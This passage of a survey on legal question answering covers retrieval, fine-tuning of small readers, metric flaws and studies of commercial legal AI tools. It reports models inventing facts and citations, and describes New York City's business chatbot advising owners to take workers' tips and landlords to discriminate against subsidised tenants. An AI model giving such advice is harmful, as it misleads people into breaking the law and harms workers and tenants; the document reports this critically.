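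Token use was about 618,000 per question, compared with 2,900 for Qwen3-8B with one rewriting. The 27-minute figure is for one desktop computer, and faster hardware would reduce it. The benchmark's recommendation for ordinary use is a single rewriting followed by dense retrieval, with repeated search for hard questions or very short prompts. Small differences between methods may not be reliable, because each language-model step ran only once and the gold articles include only those that the official solutions cite. The benchmark also didn't include rerankers, which might improve the top of the list by a similar amount with much less computation.

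## Language models as readers of retrieved articles, from 2023

Once a retriever has found useful articles, the reader model has to turn them into a correct answer. Louis and colleagues tested this step in 2023, in the study that introduced LLeQA. They gave four small open language models the top five articles retrieved by their trained bi-encoder and asked for full answers to Belgian legal questions. The better models wrote fluent French on the right subject but invented many of the details.

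### Questions answered by jurists

LLeQA's questions come from the website of Droits Quotidiens, a Belgian non-profit whose jurists explain the law to the public. The researchers collected about 2,550 questions with their answers. They dropped those whose legal references were missing, too vague (a whole statute, for instance) or outside the corpus, and grouped duplicates, which left 1,868. The corpus combines 35 Belgian codes with 34 other laws, decrees and ordinances that the jurists often cite.

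Questions average 15 words and answers average 264. The answers are long because people rarely mention their age, job or marital status, so the jurists go through the possible situations one by one. For example, when asked whether a lease for life is legal, they confirm that it is and explain that it lasts for the tenant's life, not the owner's. Several tenants can also sign together, and the lease then ends when the last of them dies.

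The median question has two gold articles. Some articles are very long, so a question's gold articles total 1,857 words on average. The data links articles to the answer as a whole, not to individual sentences.

The jurists had named the exact paragraphs only for the 195 test questions. For the other questions, GPT-3.5 selected them, given the gold articles and the jurists' answers. Louis and colleagues compared its selections with the jurists' on the test set using F1, which, unlike F2, weights precision and recall equally. GPT-3.5 scored 47.5%, compared with 27.2% for always choosing the first paragraph and 15.3% for choosing at random. GPT-4 scored 65.5% but cost about ten times as much, so the team used GPT-3.5's labels.

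### Adapting a reader through its prompt

The four readers were Vicuna, WizardLM, TÜLU and Guanaco, all 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA further trained to follow instructions.

*In-context learning* adapts a model through its prompt, without changing its weights. In the *zero-shot* setting, the prompt contains an instruction, the five retrieved articles and the question. The *one-shot* setting adds a demonstration, which is another question with its provisions and the jurists' answer. The *few-shot* setting adds as many demonstrations as the prompt can hold.

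For each test question, the system picked demonstrations from the most similar training questions. A prompt for the student's question about ending a lease might include a solved question about ending a family lease. This example would show the model how long an answer should be and how to structure it, but it would also put a notice period in the prompt that is wrong for students.

The original LLaMA models could process only 2,048 tokens at once. Louis and colleagues extended this to 8,192 by rescaling the numbers that encode each token's position, so that later positions stay within the range used in training. Few demonstrations would fit even in this longer input, because one with gold articles and an answer of average length has more than 2,100 words, and a French word often takes more than one token. This may explain why additional demonstrations changed the results so little.

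### Adapting a reader with QLoRA

*Fine-tuning* changes a model's behaviour by training it further on example answers. The team had one graphics processor with 32 GB of memory, which was not enough to update all 7 billion weights, so it used QLoRA, which trains a small number of added weights on top of a compressed model.

The added weights come from LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA keeps each weight matrix W of the model fixed and adds a correction to its output:

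output = W x + (α / r) B A x

Here x is the input vector, and A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts. The rank r sets how thin they are. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, like many matrices in a 7B LLaMA model.

| Matrix | Size | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| W, frozen | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| A, trainable | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| B, trainable | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| A and B together | | 131,072 |

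With the study's rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 weights for this matrix, or 0.8% of the number in W. The constant α was 32, which doubles the correction. The drawback is that the product BA can change the output in at most 16 independent directions.

QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which shrinks 7 billion weights from about 14 GB to 3.5 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 values. The NormalFloat4 format places these values close together near zero, where most weights lie, and keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights. The program converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever it calculates with them. During training, the error signal passes through the frozen weights but changes only A and B.

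The training loss measures how improbable the model finds the jurists' answer:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | question, provisions, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens y of the answer, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. If the answer contains the words "two months" and the model gives "two" a probability of 10%, this token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90%, it adds only 0.1. But an average answer has 264 words, and the decisive number counts no more toward the loss than any other token. A model can therefore greatly reduce its loss by learning how the jurists write, even if it still gets the periods and conditions wrong.

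Training took about 7.5 hours per model and may have processed fewer questions than the study's description suggests. Louis and colleagues report ten passes over the data in about 1,100 steps of eight questions each. That is about 880 questions per pass, but the training set has 1,472. Perhaps the program dropped questions whose articles exceeded the 4,096-token limit used for fine-tuning.

The study also describes adapters on all linear layers. In a 7B LLaMA model at rank 16, these would add about 40 million weights, or 80 MB at 16 bits each. The adapter file in Maastricht Law & Tech Lab's *wizardlm-7b-v1.0-lleqa*, the team's released version of WizardLM, is only 33.6 MB, which is consistent with adapters on the attention matrices alone.

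### Paragraph markers as evidence

Louis and colleagues wanted users to be able to check the answers, so they asked the models to name the paragraphs each answer was based on. A model had to output only an identifier for each paragraph, such as the one for Article 12, paragraph 1, and the system could then show the user the original text.

The team decided against having the model explain its reasoning in its own words because earlier research had found that language models make up convincing explanations, including for wrong answers. Such explanations are also hard to produce from several long articles. A paragraph marker avoids the risk of misstating the law because it always points to the legislature's own text. It can still point to the wrong paragraph, and even a correct marker would not prove that the model relied on that paragraph for its answer.

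### Fluent answers with invented facts

The team scored the answers with METEOR, which measures how many words an answer shares with the jurists' answer, and scored the markers by their F1 against the paragraphs the jurists had named. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Reader | METEOR, zero-shot | METEOR, one-shot | METEOR, few-shot | METEOR, fine-tuned | Best evidence F1 in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
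| Vicuna | 11.6 | 16.2 | 15.3 | 19.7 | 0.6 |
| WizardLM | 12.3 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| TÜLU | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Guanaco | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 1.3 |

Fine-tuning gave every reader its best METEOR score but barely improved evidence scores. The fine-tuned versions of Vicuna and Guanaco scored zero on evidence.

Louis and colleagues then read the answers to ten randomly chosen test questions. Guanaco often wrote nonsensical or convoluted sentences. Vicuna and WizardLM wrote excellent French that could easily persuade a layperson, but many of their facts, dates, sources and conditions appeared to be fabricated. The team had set the models to choose words with very little randomness, so randomness is unlikely to explain these problems.

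One published example concerns how to send notice to a landlord in Wallonia. According to the jurists, a tenant can use a registered letter or a bailiff, or hand the notice to the landlord, who signs and dates a copy. Without demonstrations, WizardLM generated an answer that required at least six months' notice and proof that the tenant is related to the landlord. With one demonstration, its answer recommended email. With several, its answer correctly named the registered letter but went on to discuss property tax reductions, which were off topic.

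The fine-tuned version came closest. It mentioned the registered letter, delivery by hand and the landlord's signature, but left out the bailiff. It also told the tenant to leave the notice at the landlord's payroll office and said the landlord must receive the notice within ten days of receiving it. The answer scored better because it had the jurists' vocabulary and short sentences, but a tenant could not safely follow it.

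### Why METEOR misses these errors

METEOR matches the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, first exactly, then by word stem, and finally by synonym or paraphrase. From the precision P and recall R of the matched words it computes

F = 10PR / (9P + R)

which gives most of the weight to recall. It then subtracts a penalty if the matches are scattered. If the matched words form c unbroken runs and there are m of them,

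METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (c / m)³)

Suppose the reference answer to the student's question is "You may end the lease on two months' notice". The table compares two possible answers by counting only exact word and stem matches.

| Answer | P | R | Runs / matched words | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You may end the lease on six months' notice" (wrong) | 8/9 | 8/9 | 2/8 | 0.88 |
| "A student can leave after giving notice of two months" (right) | 3/10 | 3/9 | 2/3 | 0.28 |

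The wrong answer scores three times as high because it differs from the reference by only one word. METEOR also doesn't use the articles, so it cannot detect unsupported claims.

TÜLU's low METEOR score is also partly due to the length of its answers. Its earlier training used answers averaging about 99 words, and it wrote short answers here too, which cannot match most of a 264-word reference. Part of its gain from fine-tuning may also be due to length. Louis and colleagues knew METEOR had these limits and chose it because they could not afford a full human evaluation.

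### Why the readers failed

Poor retrieval explains only part of the failure. Fewer than half of the gold articles reached the prompt, but a reader that marked exactly the right paragraphs among those retrieved would still have reached an evidence F1 of roughly 50 to 65%, far above the actual score, which was near zero.

The weakness of the models explains more. When the team was choosing a model to label paragraphs, it also tested versions of the same four models with 30 to 33 billion weights. These were given the gold articles and the jurists' answer, yet their F1 was only between 24% and 36%. Guanaco did worse than always choosing the first paragraph. The 7B readers had a harder task, because they had to write the answer themselves from mostly irrelevant articles. Their scores are so low that they probably often failed to output a usable marker.

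Machine-made labels are a weaker explanation, because the best evidence F1 was 1.3% with zero-shot prompts, which contained no labels. Errors in GPT-3.5's labels could still have misled the fine-tuned models and those that received demonstrations.

The training prompts may also have differed from the test prompts. At test time, the prompt contained the retriever's top five articles. For training, the study refers to the "set of relevant legal provisions", which suggests gold articles, but its formulas use the same symbol for both sets. If the models trained only on gold articles, they learned to treat every article in the prompt as relevant and had no training in ignoring irrelevant ones, such as the furniture rule in Article 14 of the Housing Code when a student asks about notice.

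The study did not test the readers with gold articles in the prompt, which would have shown how much of the failure was due to retrieval. It also did not test them without any articles, so its results don't show whether the retrieved articles improved the answers.

### Prompting stronger models

Models have improved so much since 2023 that a reader often needs no training on legal answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, needed only dated provisions in its prompt to do well on the German questions about recent amendments. But that score measured whether the outcome was right and did not count invented details in long answers, the main problem in LLeQA.

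In *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning*, Wang and Savelka (2026) compared the two approaches on a related task. Statutes often use vague terms, and lawyers look to court decisions for their meaning. The models ranked 26,959 sentences from court decisions by how well the sentences explain 42 terms from the United States Code. Fine-tuned versions of ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, did about as well as older models of that family. Large generative models that received only instructions did better, and the best of them beat all earlier published results. The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two groups of models also differ in size and design, but it suggests that a stronger model can help more than training examples when the task is to judge what a legal text contributes.

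### Training on statutes and retrieving them

Many Chinese systems combine training with retrieval. According to *ELLA* (2024), developers trained general models on large collections of legal text and examples, and several groups added a search for articles of law in 2023. ELLA itself adds a search for similar court cases and highlights the sentences in them that resemble the user's question. *Legal-R1* (2026) uses example answers and then reinforcement learning to train a model to search in several rounds. One of its tests shows again that some automatic scores barely reflect changes to a system. Removing the step in which a language model reorders the search results left the traditional score at about 57.4, while the grade from a language model acting as judge fell from 64.0 to 63.0.

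In 2024, Büttner and Habernal published GerLayQA, a dataset of about 21,000 questions from laypeople about German law, with answers by lawyers and the sections of the law those answers rely on. It is more than ten times as large as LLeQA.

Few countries have such collections, so some developers use a language model to write the training data. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), the model receives one section of a German statute and invents up to three everyday legal problems that the section resolves. The questions must not mention the section's number or copy its wording. The answers must name the statute and section and use only the supplied text. This trains a reader to connect ordinary language with a citation. But each example rests on a single section, so the data don't train the reader to combine provisions, as it must combine Articles 12 and 31 to answer the student's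 question.

In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) used similar data to compare training and retrieval directly. They studied Ontario's tenancy law, an act and a regulation with 358 sections in total. A language model turned the sections into 2,148 questions, and they used 1,473 of these to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with LoRA. They tested with 27 real questions from tenancy websites. An answer earned one point for the correct section and subsection, or half a point for the correct section alone.

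| Reader | Retrieved sections | Recall | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | – | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned | none | – | 0.15 |
| Original model | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Original model | 10 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned | 5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned | 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

Without retrieval, 81% of the original model's citations were to provisions that do not exist. Fine-tuning reduced this to 15%, but the model still usually cited the wrong section. It had learned the format of Ontario citations but not, reliably, which section contains which rule. Retrieval made a much larger difference, and the gap between the models with and without it is large enough to matter even with so few questions.

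The differences among the readers with retrieval are much less certain. The test had 27 questions, each worth 0.037, and the best fine-tuned reader beat the best untrained one by about one question. Asaria and colleagues chose ten sections as the final setting because it scored best on the same questions, whose answers no one had yet verified by hand. On 150 machine-written questions, which cover less common provisions, the final system scored only 0.33.

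They suggest that more search results distract an untrained reader, while a fine-tuned one can pick out the right section from a longer list. The scores fit this idea. With ten sections instead of five, the untrained reader lost points even though the gold section was present more often, and the fine-tuned reader gained. But the changes were between one and four questions, and the higher recall may explain part of the gain.

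The final system cited only provisions that exist, because its instructions limited citations to the retrieved sections. But when the search missed the governing section, as it did for about 11% of the questions, the model wrongly cited a neighbouring one. A check that only tests whether the cited section exists would not catch this error.

### More quotations, similar accuracy

A model's sources are easier to check when it quotes the law word for word. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this with 1,915 machine-written examples from 272 Canadian federal acts and regulations. In one example, an embassy buys a house for its diplomats despite a ban on purchases by non-Canadians. The model has to defend the purchase, and the decisive text is a subsection that exempts foreign states.

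One language model wrote the questions and another wrote the answers. A program then checked every quotation against the act and removed examples whose quotations it could not find. A third language model graded the reasoning in a sample of the remaining examples. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the filtered examples using rank-16 LoRA adapters, always with the text of the act or its relevant part in the prompt. They tested it on 195 questions about acts that were not in the training data, once with the act in the prompt and once without.

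| Reader | Act in prompt | Word overlap with reference (ROUGE-1) | Quotations | Share found in the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | yes | 0.20 | 57 | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuned | yes | 0.65 | 344 | 80.2% |
| Original model | no | 0.17 | 184 | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned | no | 0.52 | 273 | 16.8% |

The fine-tuned model quoted six times as often when the act was in the prompt, but the share of genuine quotations hardly changed. The number of quotations that the program could not trace to the act therefore rose from about 12 to 67. Users have many more passages to check, and about one in five is unreliable.

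Without the act, the fine-tuned model kept quoting at nearly the same rate, and most of its quotations were false. All its training examples included the act, so it had learned to quote even when it had no text to quote from.

The problem with METEOR recurs in the overlap scores. The fine-tuned model scored 0.52 without the act, even though five in six of its quotations were untraceable, while the original model scored 0.20 with the act. The same larger language model wrote both the reference answers and the training answers, so the score partly measures how well the fine-tuned model imitates the larger model's style.

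The two Canadian studies show what fine-tuning adds to a small model, which matters to an organisation that must run its system cheaply or on its own computers. Neither compares its fine-tuned model with a much stronger one that is prompted with the same provisions but not fine-tuned, so they don't show whether fine-tuning is the better choice for anyone who can use a larger model.

### Training with distractors

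A reader in use receives a mixture of relevant and irrelevant provisions, so it makes sense to train it on such mixtures. Zhang and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), in 2024. Some of its training examples combine the gold text with *distractors*, which are retrieved texts that do not help to answer the question. The others contain only distractors.

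*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the method to financial regulation. In 70% of the training examples, the prompt contains the gold passage and three distractors, and in the other 30% it contains four distractors. The distractors come from the system's own retriever, so the model is trained on the same kind of near misses it will receive later. The passages are in random order because a model might otherwise learn that the right one always comes first. The loss covers only the reasons and the answer, so the model does not learn to reproduce the regulations in its prompt. Each collection of regulations needs only 150 to 200 examples.

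For the student's question, one training prompt might contain Articles 14, 12, 9 and 31, with the full answer and its two citations as the target. Another might contain only Articles 9, 14 and 20. If the target is still "two months", the model can't derive that answer from the prompt and can reduce its loss only by memorising the rule.

*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025) describes uneven performance as a side effect of RAFT, because the trained model recalls some content from memory and reads other content from the prompt. The paper proposes supplementing the mixed training set with sets in which the contexts are all relevant or all irrelevant. A statutory rule recalled from memory may also be out of date.

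The financial system instead trains its reader on answers written by GPT-4o-mini, which is instructed to rely only on the supplied documents and to state when they do not settle the question. Under this approach, the prompt with Articles 9, 14 and 20 would train the reader to tell the student that these articles contain no rule on ending a student lease.

This works only if the distractors are irrelevant. Gold labels are often incomplete, and a good retriever will sometimes find a provision that governs the question but that no expert marked. If that provision is used as a distractor in training and the teaching model overlooks it, the reader learns to ignore valid law.

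## Commercial and public tools and the promise of reliable citations, from 2023

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that have long dominated American legal research, began selling retrieval-based question answering in late 2023. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October, and Thomson Reuters added AI-Assisted Research to its Westlaw service in November. Both companies advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. Researchers who tested the tools in 2024 found that many answers were false or cited sources that did not support them.

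### What "hallucination-free" meant

LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues collected these statements in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and noted that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them.

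The companies also used the word "hallucination" in different senses. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. The LexisNexis promise could be true only in the narrow sense that the link opens a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would keep that promise even if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation.

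They also report that Lexis+ AI, when asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, named a 2010 decision that exists but that another judge wrote. LexisNexis later stated its claim more carefully: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise may not always have held, since one user reported in 2024 that the tool had cited cases from 2025.

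### Grading the answer and its source

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from bar examination practice. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or has changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

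The team put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches the company's own practice guides. For comparison, it also put them to OpenAI's GPT-4, without giving the model any documents.

The graders first decided whether an answer was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect. If it was correct, they checked whether its main statements cited valid and relevant sources. The table applies their definitions to the example of the student who asks how to give notice under the invented Housing Code.

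| Answer | Correct? | Citation | Final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By letter or email (Article 31)" | yes | grounded | accurate |
| "By letter or email (Article 14)" | yes | misgrounded, since Article 14 is about furniture | hallucinated |
| "By letter or email" | yes | ungrounded, since there is none | incomplete |
| "Only by registered letter (Article 31)" | no | not graded | hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that" | refusal | not graded | incomplete |

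Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it follows the retrieved text, even if that text doesn't apply to the question. Magesh and colleagues also require the source to apply, so they count a faithful summary of a law from the wrong state as misgrounded. They are more lenient about completeness and count a partly complete answer as correct. For example, "You must give two months' notice (Article 12)" would pass even though it leaves out when the period begins.

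Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 of them and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.77, which suggests that the definitions were clear enough for others to apply.

### Results for the three products

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
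| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | 175 |
| GPT-4, no documents | – | – | 43% | – |

Ask Practical Law AI looks about as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because most of its answers were incomplete. Its practice guides do not contain the general body of statutes and cases. When incomplete answers are excluded, hallucinations make up about 21% of the answers from Lexis+ AI, 45% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI.

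All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the difference does not measure the effect of retrieval alone. GPT-4's prompt included an instruction not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably discouraged refusals. The vendors also disclose little about their systems, so the products may differ from GPT-4 in ways other than their access to documents.

The products showed which documents they had retrieved, but not which passages the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents with the answers to identify likely causes for each hallucination. The figures add up to more than 100% because an answer could have several causes.

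| Likely cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, statute or date, for example) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made a factual or reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from failing to find applicable law, while Westlaw's came mostly from misreading the law it found. Better search would have prevented fewer errors in Westlaw than in Lexis+ AI, because Westlaw's search results often looked relevant.

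### Errors about statutes and rules

One Westlaw answer cited a nonexistent paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as making certain filing deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court has no power to hear a late complaint. A 2004 Supreme Court decision makes it doubtful that these deadlines are jurisdictional. The idea seems to come from a 1996 court decision among the search results, so retrieval may have contributed to the error.

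In another case, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. That decision does describe the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in the same decision. A reader who checked only the passage about camping would think the citation was sound.

Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(2) admits dying declarations, which are statements by people who believe they are about to die, only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Ask Practical Law AI wrongly stated that the rule could in theory apply to any case. Anyone could catch this error by opening the rule, whereas catching the Missouri error requires reading the rest of a court decision.

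Some Westlaw answers repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the text first, then added citations and blocked any to overruled cases. If so, it removed the citation that could have warned the user but left the outdated rule in place.

The tools also answered some statutory questions well. One question contained the false premise that a six-year time limit applied to retaliation claims under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended section.

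### How far the results reach

The tested products date from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterwards, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither Protégé, the LexisNexis assistant of January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products, but they do refute the claims the companies were making at the time. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, but LLRX quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the vendors had not made their data public.

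Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only the company's more limited practice-guide tool. The company granted access after that version appeared, and the team tested AI-Assisted Research in late May.

Most of the questions concern court decisions, and many of the errors confuse what a court decided with what one party argued. Statutes don't contain parties' arguments, but they have exceptions, definitions and amendments that a model could get wrong, so the hallucination rate on statutory questions could be higher or lower.

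Westlaw's longer answers also gave it more chances to make a mistake. If errors occurred evenly throughout the text at the Lexis+ AI rate of 17% per 219 words, the probability that a 350-word answer contained at least one error would be roughly 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%. Westlaw's rate was 33%, so length might explain about half of the gap. The extra errors are still a problem for a user who has to check the whole answer.

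Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their error rates as estimates for everyday use. Easier questions would probably produce fewer errors, but lawyers need research tools most when the law is unsettled or has recently changed.

### Fifty-state surveys of unemployment law

American lawyers often need to know which states have a particular rule. The US Department of Labor publishes a yearly comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of federal lawyers more than six months to compile. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned this comparison into LaborBench, a set of questions about statutes with answers from the Department's tables.

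*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 of these questions to test the survey tools of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, along with STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, which some of the same researchers had helped to develop. The questions all have yes-or-no answers, and one type asks whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits.

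STARA splits a state's code into provisions and keeps their place in the hierarchy. It then adds the definitions, cross-referenced text and higher-level provisions that each one depends on. For example, Article 12 of the Housing Code would come with the text of Article 31. A keyword filter removes clearly off-topic provisions, and a language model judges whether each remaining one is relevant to the question. STARA can return every provision the model judges relevant, whereas an ordinary retriever returns only its first k results. Running one question across fifty states, one state at a time, takes about 3.3 hours.

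| System | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% | 81% |
| Best earlier RAG system | 66% | 81% | 57% | 67% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% | 41% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% | 64% |
| Always answering yes | 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |

Both commercial tools had a lower F1 than a program that always answers yes. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, and both tools had higher accuracy than that program. Still, a lawyer could not rely on either survey. Westlaw found most of the states that have a rule but wrongly added many others, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the states that have one. (The paper's figures vary a little, and its abstract gives the earlier RAG system an accuracy of 70%.)

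Westlaw wrongly listed 20 states in its answer to the food stamp question. The provisions it cited were real but covered related subjects, such as deducting child support from unemployment benefits. Afane and colleagues report that misgrounded citations were frequent in the Westlaw answers they sampled.

Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question may have been partly to blame for its problem, since the researchers had to shorten the accompanying explanations. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on how many states the user selected. When Afane and colleagues repeated 24 questions for three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

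The researchers also checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes. In 135, STARA was right and the Department's table omitted the rule. California, for example, can waive repayment of excess benefits if an employer pressured or induced the recipient into the overpayment, but the table lists only financial hardship as a ground for a waiver. Of the rest, 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired rules that remain in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. In the last two, STARA cited the wrong state's law.

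With these corrections, STARA's accuracy rises to 92%. That number is not comparable with the commercial scores, because the team did not check the other tools' answers as fully. In a sample of three question types, 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw were valid, as were 3 of 8 from Lexis+ AI. STARA would still be far ahead if those shares held throughout, which would add about four points to Westlaw's accuracy and about two to Lexis+ AI's, before subtracting points for newly discovered rules that they had missed.

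STARA also missed 69 rules. Two question types account for 24 of these, probably because the keyword filter removed provisions with unusual wording. Other missed rules were in regulations, which STARA did not search. The filter saves computing time but, like keyword search, can miss relevant provisions that use different terms.

### AI products compared with lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), published in October by the testing company Vals AI, compares Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with web search against lawyers who had no generative AI. It covers about 200 questions on American law from large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

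The three legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers averaged 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal products averaged 76% for the quality of their sources, compared with 70% for ChatGPT.

These figures reflect points earned, not the share of answers that were correct. An answer with the right conclusion and minor errors could earn two of three points for accuracy, whereas the Magesh study counted any answer containing a false statement as a hallucination. The source score also combines several problems, so it does not show how often a citation failed to support a statement. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for leaving out details the graders expected.

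The statutory examples suggest where the products still had trouble. All of them, and the lawyers, did almost perfectly on a question that named the relevant federal rule. Another question was what happens under California law if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and found the right section. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question. The correct answer to the only fifty-state question was that three states require a uniform application form for hospital financial assistance, but none of the legal products found all three. ChatGPT's answer was substantively correct but cited an article on the subject instead of the statutes.

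The results omit the three largest providers of AI legal research. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. The results may therefore favour products that their makers were confident about.

Thomson Reuters (2026) published its own test with 53 research questions in July. The company reported that models connected to Westlaw and Practical Law gave more complete and better supported answers than leading models with web search. A language model compared the claims in each answer with their cited sources. The company's own experts wrote the questions and the grading criteria, so the test is weaker evidence than an outside one. The company's advertising has become more cautious. *Beyond chatbots* claims only that building on Westlaw and Practical Law "reduces hallucination risk".

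### False quotations in a court brief

By the time of the LaborBench test, courts worldwide had dealt with more than four hundred cases of AI-invented citations or statutes. Afane and colleagues note that most came from consumer chatbots, not legal research products. One exception is *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, in which the errors came from the legal research product CoCounsel.

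Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* describes a court-appointed defence lawyer who had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel and use it to draft the appeal briefs. The briefs cited real cases but contained quotations that the judges could not find in any relevant source. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprints the court's discussion of two misrepresented decisions on section 3B1.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines, which increases the sentence for leading a crime. According to the main brief, an earlier court had reversed such an increase, but that court had upheld it.

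The judges distinguished these errors from invented cases, such as those collected in the 2025 decision *Sanders v. United States*, but held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer. They removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The decision shows that a product built on a legal database can still produce false quotations. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and errors that lawyers catch before filing do not appear in court records.

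### New York City's business chatbot

Public authorities have made similar promises to people who are less able to check the answers. In October 2023 New York City introduced the MyCity chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to help business owners follow the rules. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", according to THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

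Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's chatbot in 2024. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, it told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and advised landlords how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 housing subsidies. The search may have failed, the model may have misread a page, or it may have answered from memory, and the wrong answers alone are not enough to tell which. But web pages that explain the law to businesses are a weaker basis for answers than the law itself, because they may omit the prohibition that decides a question.

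New York City kept the chatbot online and changed the warning on its page. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes the new warning, which told users to "always double-check" answers using the links and not to treat them as legal advice. Business owners therefore still had to do the legal research that the chatbot was meant to do for them.

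In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced he would close it. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) puts the reported cost of building its foundations at nearly $600,000. City & State (2026) reported that the chatbot was gone by July.

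## Measuring whether a cited provision supports the claim, from 2024

Magesh and colleagues had people grade every answer and citation, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for each new system. Other researchers have tried to automate the work. Most of their methods test for *entailment*. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. These methods use a language model to check whether the cited provision entails the claim.

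### Citation recall and precision

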